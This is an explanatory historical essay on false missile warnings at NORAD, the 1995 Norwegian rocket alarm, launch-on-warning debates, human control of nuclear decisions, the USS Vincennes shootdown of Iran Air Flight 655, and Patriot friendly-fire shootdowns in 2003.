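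The alert continued long after people began to doubt it. The Pentagon's duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference so that everyone would know there was no attack. But such a conference also triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, slightly longer than a missile would take to arrive from Russia.

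On 6 June NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. A program change made after the earlier alarm did not prevent them. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. The Strategic Air Command ended its alert after 17 minutes.

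The repairs went beyond the chip. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and installed a screen that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other posts. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the bombers. After the November alarm, NORAD had also moved its software testing to a separate site, at a cost of $16 million. But GAO reported in 1985 that false events had continued.

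Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June, because people had recognized that the data were false. GAO thought that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Both could be true, because Soviet officers might have reacted to American alert measures without knowing what had caused them. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written to Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

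Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that the same faults could have had worse results during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. Sensor data from a real test could have given the false display some support. The senators also asked whether the controllers, having rejected stray data, could have recognised a real attack that followed.

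### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights, and a Russian early-warning radar detected it. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar's crew. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase allowed him to consult his commanders and authorise a launch.

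One rocket could be alarming because an attack might begin with a single missile. Postol (2022), in *Route to Armageddon*, shows the rocket's path beside a diagram of a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. The explosion's X-rays would ionise the air at 60 to 80 kilometres, and that layer would absorb the radar's signals, so the radar could not detect any missiles that followed. An officer who feared this kind of attack could not treat a small number of missiles as a sign of a false alarm, as Petrov had.

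There is little evidence that the incident was one of the closest approaches to nuclear war, as some writers claim. Much of that evidence rests on a remark Yeltsin made during an unpopular war in Chechnya, when he had reason to look firmly in command. There is no public evidence that Russia prepared its missiles for launch. A milder reading is that the radar crew reported an unknown rocket, their superiors passed the report up, and everyone relaxed once its path led away from Russia. But if Yeltsin did use the briefcase, the alarm reached a higher level than the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, none of which led to a conference with the president.

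### How cross-checks can fail

Two sensors are only as independent as the equipment that carries their data to the people who read it. The American satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data directly to all four command posts. The other radars, including those that watched for intercontinental missiles, sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. A fault at NORAD could therefore have given every post the same wrong radar report, and officers outside NORAD would have had only the satellite data to check it against.

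Separate computers reduce that risk but can produce different results. GAO found in 1986 that NORAD and the other command posts processed data differently, so their assessments of a real attack might have conflicted and caused momentary confusion.

Lost communications make a warning harder to check. In November 1979 officers knew that the sensors reporting no missiles were working, but in a war they might not know this. A radar may stop reporting because a cable has failed or because a missile has destroyed it. Officers who still required confirmation from a second sensor could then miss a real attack, while officers who treated the lost signal as confirmation could mistake a failed cable for an attack.

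Commanders tend to accept weaker evidence when they have less time. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction on warning from U.S. Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, the instruction puts speed first and accepts more false reports. Warning of a nuclear attack on the United States must be "unambiguous" as well as timely. According to the instruction, however, no setting can eliminate false reports.

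### Whether to launch before the missiles land

A false alarm could do more harm if a country is prepared to launch on warning. In the United States this option is usually called "launch under attack". Its supporters argue that it deters a first strike. Missiles in silos cannot move, so an enemy might hope to destroy them and the command system, but that hope weakens if the president can launch the missiles before they are hit. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, adds that a president can always wait for more information, but that waiting could sometimes leave the country worse off.

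Critics answer that the option turns a false alarm into a possible cause of war. If a president had launched in response to one of the Cold War's false warnings, he could not have recalled the missiles. Without the option, he would have to wait for better evidence. Odom also opposed it, in a memo that the National Security Archive published. He thought warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack, and that a quick launch would hit empty Soviet silos. He advised cancelling the option, but his superiors disregarded him.

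Defenders reply that nothing compels a president to launch on a warning, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* notes, and that American forces can survive a first attack. Submarines at sea are the hardest to destroy, and bombers can take off early. But this reply also weakens the case for launching quickly, because forces that can survive and retaliate already provide much of the deterrence. The strongest remaining argument for launching quickly is that surviving submarines would be of little use if an attack left nobody able to order them to fire.

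The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that false warnings were common enough to worry about. Officers rejected them before the president had to decide, so the alarms are not evidence that a president would have believed one.

China may now face the same choice. In December 2025 the Pentagon assessed that China uses satellites and large radars to detect incoming missiles, so that it can strike back before they explode. The Jamestown Foundation warns that this posture makes false signals and misread data more likely to cause escalation.

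### Human control of nuclear decisions

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI), should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear command and control* records that a senior U.S. defence official repeated the American position to The Washington Post in February 2026. The official said that there would be "a human in the loop" on every decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the Pentagon was not considering a policy of giving that decision to AI.

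Neither statement rules out AI in the systems that detect and assess an attack. In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, supported using AI to help commanders process information but said that it must never make the decision for them.

A promise of human control can also cover very different arrangements. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, kept humans in the loop by leaving the last step to a few officers in a bunker. It could start a semi-automatic nuclear strike if, for example, nuclear bombs were exploding and contact with the country's leaders had been lost.

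In 1979 and 1980, American officers could reject false warnings of attack because they had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. If AI software merged all the sensor data before anyone saw it, a person could still make the final decision but would have no separate evidence to check the software against.

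## How correct radar data became a wrong report aboard USS Vincennes

In November 1979, American officers recognised that an apparent attack was false by checking their displays against sensor data. The crew of USS *Vincennes* could have made a similar check on 3 July 1988. Their radar showed Iran Air Flight 655 climbing steadily along an airline route, and any operator who selected its track could read its altitude. But the captain, Will Rogers, fired after his officers told him that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship.

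The ship's computers recorded the aircraft's flight and many of the operators' actions at their consoles. Rear Admiral Fogarty's investigators compared these tapes with the crew's testimony, and the U.S. Department of Defense published their report with names and some passages removed. The tapes do not show what Rogers and the two officers beside him had selected on their consoles, and nobody recorded the ship's internal voice circuits. The evidence for who said what, and when, therefore comes mostly from the crew's memories, which they described after learning that they had shot down an airliner.

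### The attack on USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter approached the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis on the *Vincennes* case, describes how late the crew reacted. When the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to warn the pilot, but the officer in charge told him to wait because the aircraft might turn. The pilot fired one missile at 22.5 miles and another at about 15. The crew first warned him when he was about 12 miles away. Both missiles hit the ship, killing 37 sailors.

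American commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules of engagement, which did not require them to wait until someone shot at them. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and crews. In September 1987 the United States told aircraft operators to monitor the distress frequencies in the Gulf and be ready to identify themselves, because an aircraft that did not answer might be at risk.

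The new rules still left the decision to the captain, but after *Stark* a captain could easily imagine the harm that waiting might cause. The worse that harm seems, the less evidence a captain needs before firing looks justified. Fogarty listed *Stark* among the reasons for Rogers's decision.

Rogers also had more recent reasons. On 18 April 1988, Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas during a battle with American ships. Both airliners and military aircraft used the airport. Iran had since moved F-14s there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend.

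The threat an F-14 posed to a ship was less clear. *Vincennes* had received intelligence that a pilot would have to come within two miles to drop bombs. Maverick missiles could hit a ship from up to 13 miles away, but Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that there was no intelligence that Iran had fitted them to its F-14s. American analysts only thought it was possible. A captain who expected only bombs could have let the aircraft come several miles closer before deciding whether to fire.

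### From detection to firing

On the morning of 3 July, *Vincennes* and the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One group had fired at *Vincennes*'s helicopter, and the two American ships opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Four minutes later, Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes behind schedule. The table combines altitudes from the ship's radar with events investigators reconstructed from the tapes and testimony.

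| Iranian time | Distance in nautical miles | Recorded altitude in feet | Events aboard *Vincennes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The crew broadcasts the first warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
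| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship reports that it intends to fire at 20 miles, and an officer suggests an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Rogers decides to fire late in this minute or just after it |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |

The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

The gunfight took up most of Rogers's attention. At 10:20 a round stuck in the forward gun, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots so that the aft gun could fire. Books and loose equipment fell from desks and consoles in the control room. Rogers relied on Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig, who sat beside him, for information about aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* named Lustig when the Pentagon released the findings that August.

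The crew broadcast repeated warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies, but the aircraft did not answer or turn. Its lack of response was weaker evidence of hostility than it seemed. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two air traffic control centres. If he was listening, he might not have realised that the ship meant him. The crew addressed the civil warnings to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft, giving its course, speed and position, and addressed some of the military warnings to an "Iranian F-14". Fogarty recommended that future warnings include the aircraft's transponder code, which a pilot could recognise as his own.

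Obeying a warning could also be dangerous. On 8 June, a British Airways pilot turned as the frigate USS *Halyburton* directed and immediately had a near miss with another civilian aircraft.

Lustig wanted to fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles. Rogers refused, according to General Crist of U.S. Central Command, because the ship had detected no radar transmissions from an F-14. But an F-14 could fly with its radar off, so the aircraft could still have been one. Rogers ordered his crew to illuminate the aircraft with the ship's fire-control radar, which can provoke a reaction from a military pilot whose equipment detects it. One officer later remembered the aircraft appearing to turn towards *Montgomery* after this order. But Dotterway, drawing on Senate testimony, writes that a procedural mistake kept the radar from illuminating the aircraft until the missiles were about to launch. An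 airliner would not normally have carried equipment to detect the radar anyway.

Rogers waited another minute or more, which Fogarty counted in his favour. Lustig could have used that time to check the altitude on his own console, but he didn't.

### One reply from the wrong aircraft

The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 mainly because of one IFF reply. The identification supervisor had selected Flight 655's track as it left Bandar Abbas and queried it with a separate unit at his console. This unit accepted replies only from a chosen distance, called the range gate. The gate was set on the airport and didn't follow the selected track unless the supervisor moved it by hand. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the gate, while the airliner flew towards the ship.

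The unit was then querying the airport rather than the airliner. The weather that morning had created a duct, a layer of air that bends radio waves so that they travel further than usual along the surface. A reply from a military aircraft on the ground could therefore reach the ship from more than 40 miles away. The supervisor saw a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced the code over the internal circuits and reported a possible F-14.

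Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the reply. Fogarty thought it could have been a fighter or a C-130 transport, and Crist called the explanation plausible but said nobody could verify the source. The evidence that Flight 655 did not send it is much stronger. The main Aegis system, which matched each reply to a track, received only the airliner's civil code, Mode 3 6760. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft that could transmit in Mode 2.

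The crew had a chance to catch the mistake. After hearing the report, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the air picture up to date, queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode 3 reply. The one piece of evidence for an F-14 had not reappeared, which should have made the crew less confident in that identification. The reply did not prove that the aircraft was an airliner, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3.

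An assistant labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of Rogers. The screen did not show that the label came from one supervisor's reading of one reply.

Checking the timetable did not correct the mistake either. When the track first appeared, the supervisor looked for a matching flight, but Flight 655 was scheduled to leave at 9:50. Dotterway writes that the supervisor ruled it out because it was so late. Cox also blames the dark control room and a difference in time zones. No other airliner was due to leave Bandar Abbas until 12:40, so a civilian aircraft taking off at 10:17 was most likely the 9:50 flight running late.

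At about 10:21, one officer saw the track rising slowly at 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told Rogers and Lustig that it was a "possible COMAIR", using the Navy's abbreviation for commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. The investigators' chronology records no further discussion of the suggestion.

### A descent that never happened

The range and altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that it was descending. He worried that the others would forget the aircraft during the gunfight, so he spoke whenever there was a gap on the crowded circuit, and by the end he was reportedly yelling.

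His own console should have shown the altitude rising. Three other people supported his report, but Crowe was not sure they had reached the same conclusion independently. They had all been listening to the same circuits, so their agreement may have added little evidence of a descent.

Lustig accepted the reports and told Rogers that the aircraft was descending rapidly towards the ship. Lustig had a readout directly in front of him, and Crist wrote that a quick look would have shown him that the aircraft was climbing. Crist added that the coordinator's increasingly hysterical tone was another reason to check. Lustig testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and that he had worked with these people and found them reliable.

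Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much time Lustig had. Crist described him passing on the wrong reports during the final minute and 40 seconds. Crowe put the interval between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds. Some of the crew remembered hearing about a descent earlier, when the aircraft was around 20 miles away. Even on Crowe's timing, Lustig could have checked the aircraft's altitude on a display, although he was also handling the ship's radio communications with the task-force commander.

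The displays made this check harder than it should have been. The large screens did not show altitude, so an operator had to find it in the text readout on his own console. The readout showed the current altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so he had to compare two readings. Rogers rarely used his own readout because he preferred to rely on operators who had more practice with it. During the gunfight, he had selected the boats on it.

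Crowe visited a mock-up of the system after the shootdown. He thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and he suggested that the Navy look into showing the words "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

Fogarty had two explanations for the coordinator's mistake. The coordinator might have called out only the distance, which others heard as altitude, or confused the two numbers on his readout. Either way, an aircraft 11, 10 and then 9 miles away would seem to be at 11,000, 10,000 and then 9,000 feet. This would match the descent of 1,000 feet per mile that, according to Crist, the coordinator reported. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

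Fogarty also asked a Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist whether stress could have affected what the crew saw. They arrived after the formal hearing had closed. Their explanation was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that events are following a familiar pattern unconsciously changes or rejects evidence that does not fit. The coordinator was certain that he was watching an F-14 that was ignoring warnings, and an F-14 about to attack would be expected to descend.

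Scenario fulfillment fits the order of events, because the correct altitude reports gave way to wrong ones only after the crew had settled on an F-14. It would also explain why several people remembered the aircraft as lower and faster than it was. But it is hard to test, because almost any mistake that makes an aircraft seem more threatening could count as an example, including one that began with a misread number. Crowe acknowledged that the investigation had not satisfactorily explained why the crew believed the aircraft was descending.

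Rogers had also moved his most trusted air-warfare officer, Lustig, to the seat beside him and left a less experienced man in charge of the air-warfare consoles. Fogarty found that the coordinator thought this man was a weak leader and took over much of his role. Crist concluded that the change had removed a second check on reports before they reached the captain, but did not think Rogers could have foreseen this.

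### Whether the crew confused two track numbers

Rogers later gave Dotterway a different explanation for the reports of a descent. *Vincennes* first numbered Flight 655 as track 4474. The frigate USS *Sides*, which shared its radar picture with *Vincennes* over a data link, had detected the same aircraft and eventually numbered it 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks and automatically adopted *Sides*'s number, but had no feature to alert operators to the change.

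The number 4474 was now free. Another American ship assigned it to a U.S. Navy A-6 attack aircraft that was descending over the Gulf of Oman, and data from a British warship brought that track into *Vincennes*'s system. When Flight 655 was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" By his account, an operator typed in the number instead of selecting Flight 655's symbol and reported that 4474 was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. If so, the operator accurately reported the A-6's movements instead of Flight 655's.

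The tapes partly support him. At 10:22 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when it was flying at 448 knots at 11,900 feet. Two crew members remembered Flight 655 flying at 445 and 450 knots, much closer to the A-6's speed than to the airliner's recorded 380.

Dotterway also compared recorded and remembered altitudes. She calculated the correlation between altitude and time, which is +1 for a perfectly steady climb and −1 for a perfectly steady descent. It was about +0.98 for the recorded altitudes and about −0.49 for the remembered ones. She concluded that the data supported Rogers. But the remembered altitudes would also have fallen if the coordinator had misread his own display, or if people later confused what they saw before the missiles hit with what they saw afterwards. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet, which according to Fogarty was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds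 after the first missile hit it.

Other facts also make it doubtful that the track numbers explain everything. The operator would have had to overlook that the second track was 110 miles away and in a different direction, and he did not testify that he read its altitude aloud. The coordinator also remembered Flight 655 at its correct altitude of 11,000 feet when it was 15 miles away, after the operator had selected the other track. The coordinator's later reports of a descent need a separate explanation.

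Fogarty rejected the idea of a mix-up over the data link because no two aircraft had shared the track number 4131. But this does not fully answer Rogers, whose argument was about the reuse of 4474. Cox presents the track-number confusion as established fact, while *The Vicennes incident*, a paper written more than five years after the shootdown, treats it as one possible explanation. The confusion may well have started or reinforced the belief that the aircraft was descending, but it does not easily explain all the wrong reports.

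### What USS Sides concluded

The crew of *Sides*, about 18 miles from *Vincennes*, tracked the same aircraft, read its civil IFF code and saw it climb steadily. Two of them thought it was a Haj flight, the crews' nickname for the regular service from Bandar Abbas, and one remembered telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. An observer described growing excitement and yelling in the control room about a commercial aircraft.

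The captain, David Carlson, decided that the aircraft was not a threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, he thought track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

The two ships' circumstances were less alike than Rochlin (1990) suggests in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, which argues that the simpler ship, *Sides*, identified the airliner correctly "in precisely the same circumstances" in which the more advanced *Vincennes* failed. *Sides* was not in the gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying towards it. According to Fogarty, Carlson also considered how far away the aircraft would pass and how little an F-14 could do to a ship. Both were reasons not to feel threatened even if the aircraft was a fighter. The comparison does show that a crew could read the altitude and the civil code correctly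 that morning, even after hearing *Vincennes* call the aircraft an F-14.

### The official verdict

Fogarty found that nobody in the Navy had been negligent and recommended no disciplinary action. Crist agreed that Rogers had made the correct decision on the facts available to him, but issued Lustig a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. The Los Angeles Times reported that Fogarty's panel had recommended the letter, but the published documents show that Crist issued it on his own initiative.

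Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter. He did not think Lustig was culpable, and he pointed out that such a letter was supposed to be private and have no effect on an officer's career, which was hardly possible given the publicity. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, ordered its withdrawal on 19 August 1988. Rogers received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, at the end of his tour.

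The senior officers agreed less on whether the mistakes had changed the outcome. Crist thought that Lustig's last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one report had decided the outcome. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and a climbing aircraft could still have attacked within the next nine miles. Carlucci agreed that the mistakes did not appear decisive, even taken together.

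Crowe may be right that Rogers would have fired anyway. If he is, an airliner that took off late from Bandar Abbas, flew its normal route and failed to answer was likely to be shot down whenever an American ship in its path was fighting gunboats. That would be a serious fault in how the Navy was operating, even if no sailor had misread anything. Crowe's argument is also hard to reconcile with Fogarty's opinion that altitude was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

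Crowe and Carlucci placed most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle that Iranian boats had started. Rochlin considers this a distraction, partly because nobody outside Iran knew what the airport's controllers had known about the fighting.

The finding that Aegis had worked as designed was accurate, but the design was part of the problem. Fogarty asked the Navy to look into both the altitude display and a range gate that would follow the selected track. He also wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were meant mainly for the open ocean, where a crew would have more time.

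### Criticism of the ship's conduct

Rogers's critics argue that he did not have to be in the gunfight. According to Cox, he had moved *Vincennes* 50 miles from its assigned station that morning before the destroyer squadron's commander countermanded the move. The ship's helicopter kept following the gunboats, which were still in Iranian waters. One boat fired about ten rounds ahead of the helicopter, which Cox thinks was probably a warning. Rogers then turned back at full speed and entered Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders.

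The task-force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, did not know where *Vincennes* was when he allowed it to open fire. The first public version of Fogarty's report left out the ship's entry into Iranian waters. Crowe told the press that the ship had been in international waters and later admitted this was wrong. The crew had made the same claim in warnings to Flight 655.

The ship's position matters because the gunfight created much of the pressure on Rogers. The fight distracted him from the aircraft, led to the violent turn and made an approaching aircraft look like part of a coordinated attack. Cox writes that some naval officers thought Rogers had got himself into "a jam of his own making".

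Fogarty found that the boats had fired on both ships and kept closing in, and that Rogers had been prepared to break off until the boats turned towards him. Rogers's defenders can cite both findings, but neither rebuts the complaint that he had pursued the boats into waters he had been ordered not to enter.

The head of the Navy, Admiral Carlisle Trost, had objected to sending a cruiser as advanced as *Vincennes* into the confined waters of the Gulf. Crowe defended the deployment because Iran was preparing sites for Silkworm anti-ship missiles near the Strait of Hormuz, and Aegis was the best available defence against them.

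Rochlin's main criticism is of the inquiry. He thinks the Navy's tradition of holding the captain responsible led it to ask whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew, when it would have been more useful to ask why he had so little accurate information. This is somewhat unfair to Fogarty, whose report examined the displays, the IFF unit and the organisation of the control room in detail. But Rochlin argues that once the Navy had cleared the crew, it was too ready to attribute the rest to the misfortunes of war. Psychologists who testified to Congress that October also wanted more attention to the technical systems around the crew, and called for more research on decisions under stress.

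### Whether the crew deferred to a machine

There is a good case that the crew ignored correct data from the automated system. The coordinator contradicted his own readout, Lustig did not look at his, and Rogers was watching the boats. Lustig said he had trusted people over data. On this view, the incident was close to the opposite of automation bias, because the crew would have done better to follow the system.

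The identification supervisor's mistake, however, was much closer to automation bias. He saw a military code on his console while he had Flight 655 selected and reasonably assumed that the code belonged to that flight. He trusted the readout even though the main system showed only a civil code. If Rogers is right about the track numbers, another operator made much the same mistake when he typed in 4474 and read out the altitude of an A-6.

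In both cases the information was correct but was about another aircraft. The supervisor needed to know where the range gate was, and the operator needed to know that the track number had changed.

The misread altitude is harder to blame on automation. Unless the coordinator was looking at the wrong track, his console showed the correct altitude and he reported something else. Lustig deferred to him, and Rogers deferred to Lustig. Crowe defended this kind of trust because nobody in a battle can check every report. But he thought the officers running the air battle should confirm important reports, such as a descent, particularly when they change the assessment of the threat just as the captain is about to fire.

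The clearest case of deference to a machine may have been aboard *Sides*. According to Cox, Carlson thought the aircraft was an airliner but did not tell *Vincennes* because he assumed that Rogers had better information from the ship's Aegis radar. The radar data were as good as Carlson assumed, but he could not have known that Rogers's officers were reporting something different to Rogers.

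## How Patriot classified friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003

Patriot's software automatically classifies the objects it tracks and displays the result to its operators, whereas Aegis left the crew of *Vincennes* to decide what kind of aircraft they were tracking. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot repeatedly labelled friendly aircraft as missiles and displayed missiles that did not exist. Most of these errors did no harm, but Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

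The Ministry of Defence published a detailed summary of the British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, released much less about the F/A-18 shootdown, so the fullest accounts of that case come from two people. Hawley, the engineering psychologist, began studying both shootdowns for the Army in 2004. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes what he saw as a television reporter with the battalion that shot down the F/A-18, and what unnamed Army sources told him after he left the unit.

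### From flight path to symbol

According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Patriot's software uses a track's altitude, speed and trajectory to distinguish aircraft from missiles, identify a missile's type and predict where it will land. An operator sees the track as a symbol on his screen and has to press a tab to see its figures, which the Army calls track amplification data. These would show whether the object is moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft.

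A ballistic missile should be easy to tell from an aircraft. After its motor burns out, it coasts along a curve that depends mostly on its speed and gravity, so computers can calculate where it came from and where it will land. Aircraft do not follow such a curve. An anti-radiation missile is harder to classify because it steers towards its target radar, often while descending, and an aircraft coming in to land near a Patriot battery can look much the same.

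The lack of an IFF reply was also one of the software's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, and an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have ruled that label out. This criterion was sensible because missiles do not carry transponders, but a single broken transponder removes the best evidence that an aircraft is not a missile.

The label can change because the software keeps comparing the track with its criteria as the object moves. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports that in 2003 the computers usually corrected their mistakes without help. An operator who doubted a symbol could therefore check it by waiting, if he had time.

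### How the automatic mode came into use

Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed for nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted a high risk of hitting the wrong object. Some Army officers wanted to use the mode routinely when Patriot entered service in 1984, but units were officially instructed not to. According to Hawley, the Army included the mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

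The Army changed its mind about Patriot's automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. Upgrades had given Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, but Iraq's Scuds came in too fast for crews to manage each step themselves, so they switched to automatic. Speed was still a good reason to use the mode in 2003, when a crew had only about 90 seconds to detect and engage one of Iraq's short-range FROG-7 rockets.

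Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991. None ended in a shootdown, and he thinks Patriot's success in that war made the Army complacent. That success was much smaller than the Army believed. President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that it had destroyed at most four of 47.

That same year Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army against relying on the automatic mode. He raised this with the people who developed the system and its training, but "got nowhere". After the 2003 shootdowns, he gave the paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

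Hawley is the only source for this account of his own foresight, but the test record supports him. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report that found "very high 'fratricide' levels" (fratricide is an attack on one's own side) in tests in the early 1990s. The military also confirmed errors in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot unit would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s if its simulated missiles had been real.

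Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's weapons testing from 1994 to 2001, said hitting the target had taken priority over avoiding friendly fire. Consistent with his account, the Pentagon had invested $3 billion since 1991 in Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, Coyle says the radar was good enough to tell an aircraft from a missile, but he was not sure the programmers had written the software to use the radar's data properly.

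There were also more recent warnings. A Patriot battery in Jordan had trouble with false missile tracks before the invasion, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units in Kuwait. Riggs watched soldiers there stare at the symbol for an incoming ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, threw open the door and yelled, "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

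Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen such false tracks before they came to Kuwait. An officer reported them to higher command every day, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them. The soldiers knew that some of the missiles the system reported were false, but could not reliably tell which ones.

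### The Tornado

On the third day of the war, a Patriot battery fired at a target that did not exist. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes the battery's log, which records that the battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and that the missile launched before the crew could override it. About 12 hours later, another battery shot down the Tornado.

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March (still 22 March in London). It had followed the published speeds and heights and had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles aimed at the troops it protected. Its display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The crew queried the track, got no IFF reply and fired. The Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet and instantly killed the two men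 aboard, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The battery had no orders to defend the area against aircraft, but its rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence. An anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the crew's own radar, so waiting could have put them in danger.

The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the programmers had written them to cover the many types in use around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began descending towards the base. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria might have missed an unexpected weapon, but the Board evidently considered this a smaller risk than hitting one of the many friendly aircraft overhead.

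ZG710 did not reply to the query because its transponder had a fault. The Board ruled out that the navigator had switched it off. It thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause, and found that the cockpit might not show every failure of this kind. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, and a British air-defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported nothing wrong. But the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. Main and Williams may have flown to Iraq and back without a working transponder, and they could not use the procedures for returning without one because they did not know it had failed.

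The battery could query aircraft in Mode 4, but nobody had loaded its codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that every coalition aircraft used. The Board concluded that this had made the accident more likely. Loading the codes might have saved the aircraft if the fault affected only Mode 4, but not if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, since the aircraft could not then have answered a Mode 1 query either.

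The crew's own IFF query also added little evidence, because their software had already counted the lack of a reply as a reason to classify the track as a missile. Getting no answer again probably still felt like confirmation to the crew.

The battery was working largely alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so the crew did not have the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The Board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also suspected that poor communications were part of the reason the crew did not receive the Mode 1 codes.

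The crew had about a minute to decide. The Board found that if they had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Army had taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised against generic threats and spent little time on Iraq's actual weapons or on recognising false alarms. Few crews with that training would have waited when a missile appeared to be heading for them.

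Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's decision to rely on the automatic mode. This explanation is only partly convincing for the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew that considered the track and launched a missile at it, which a crew in semi-automatic mode could also have done. Requiring the crew's consent would not have helped much, because they had no better information than the software and believed what it showed them.

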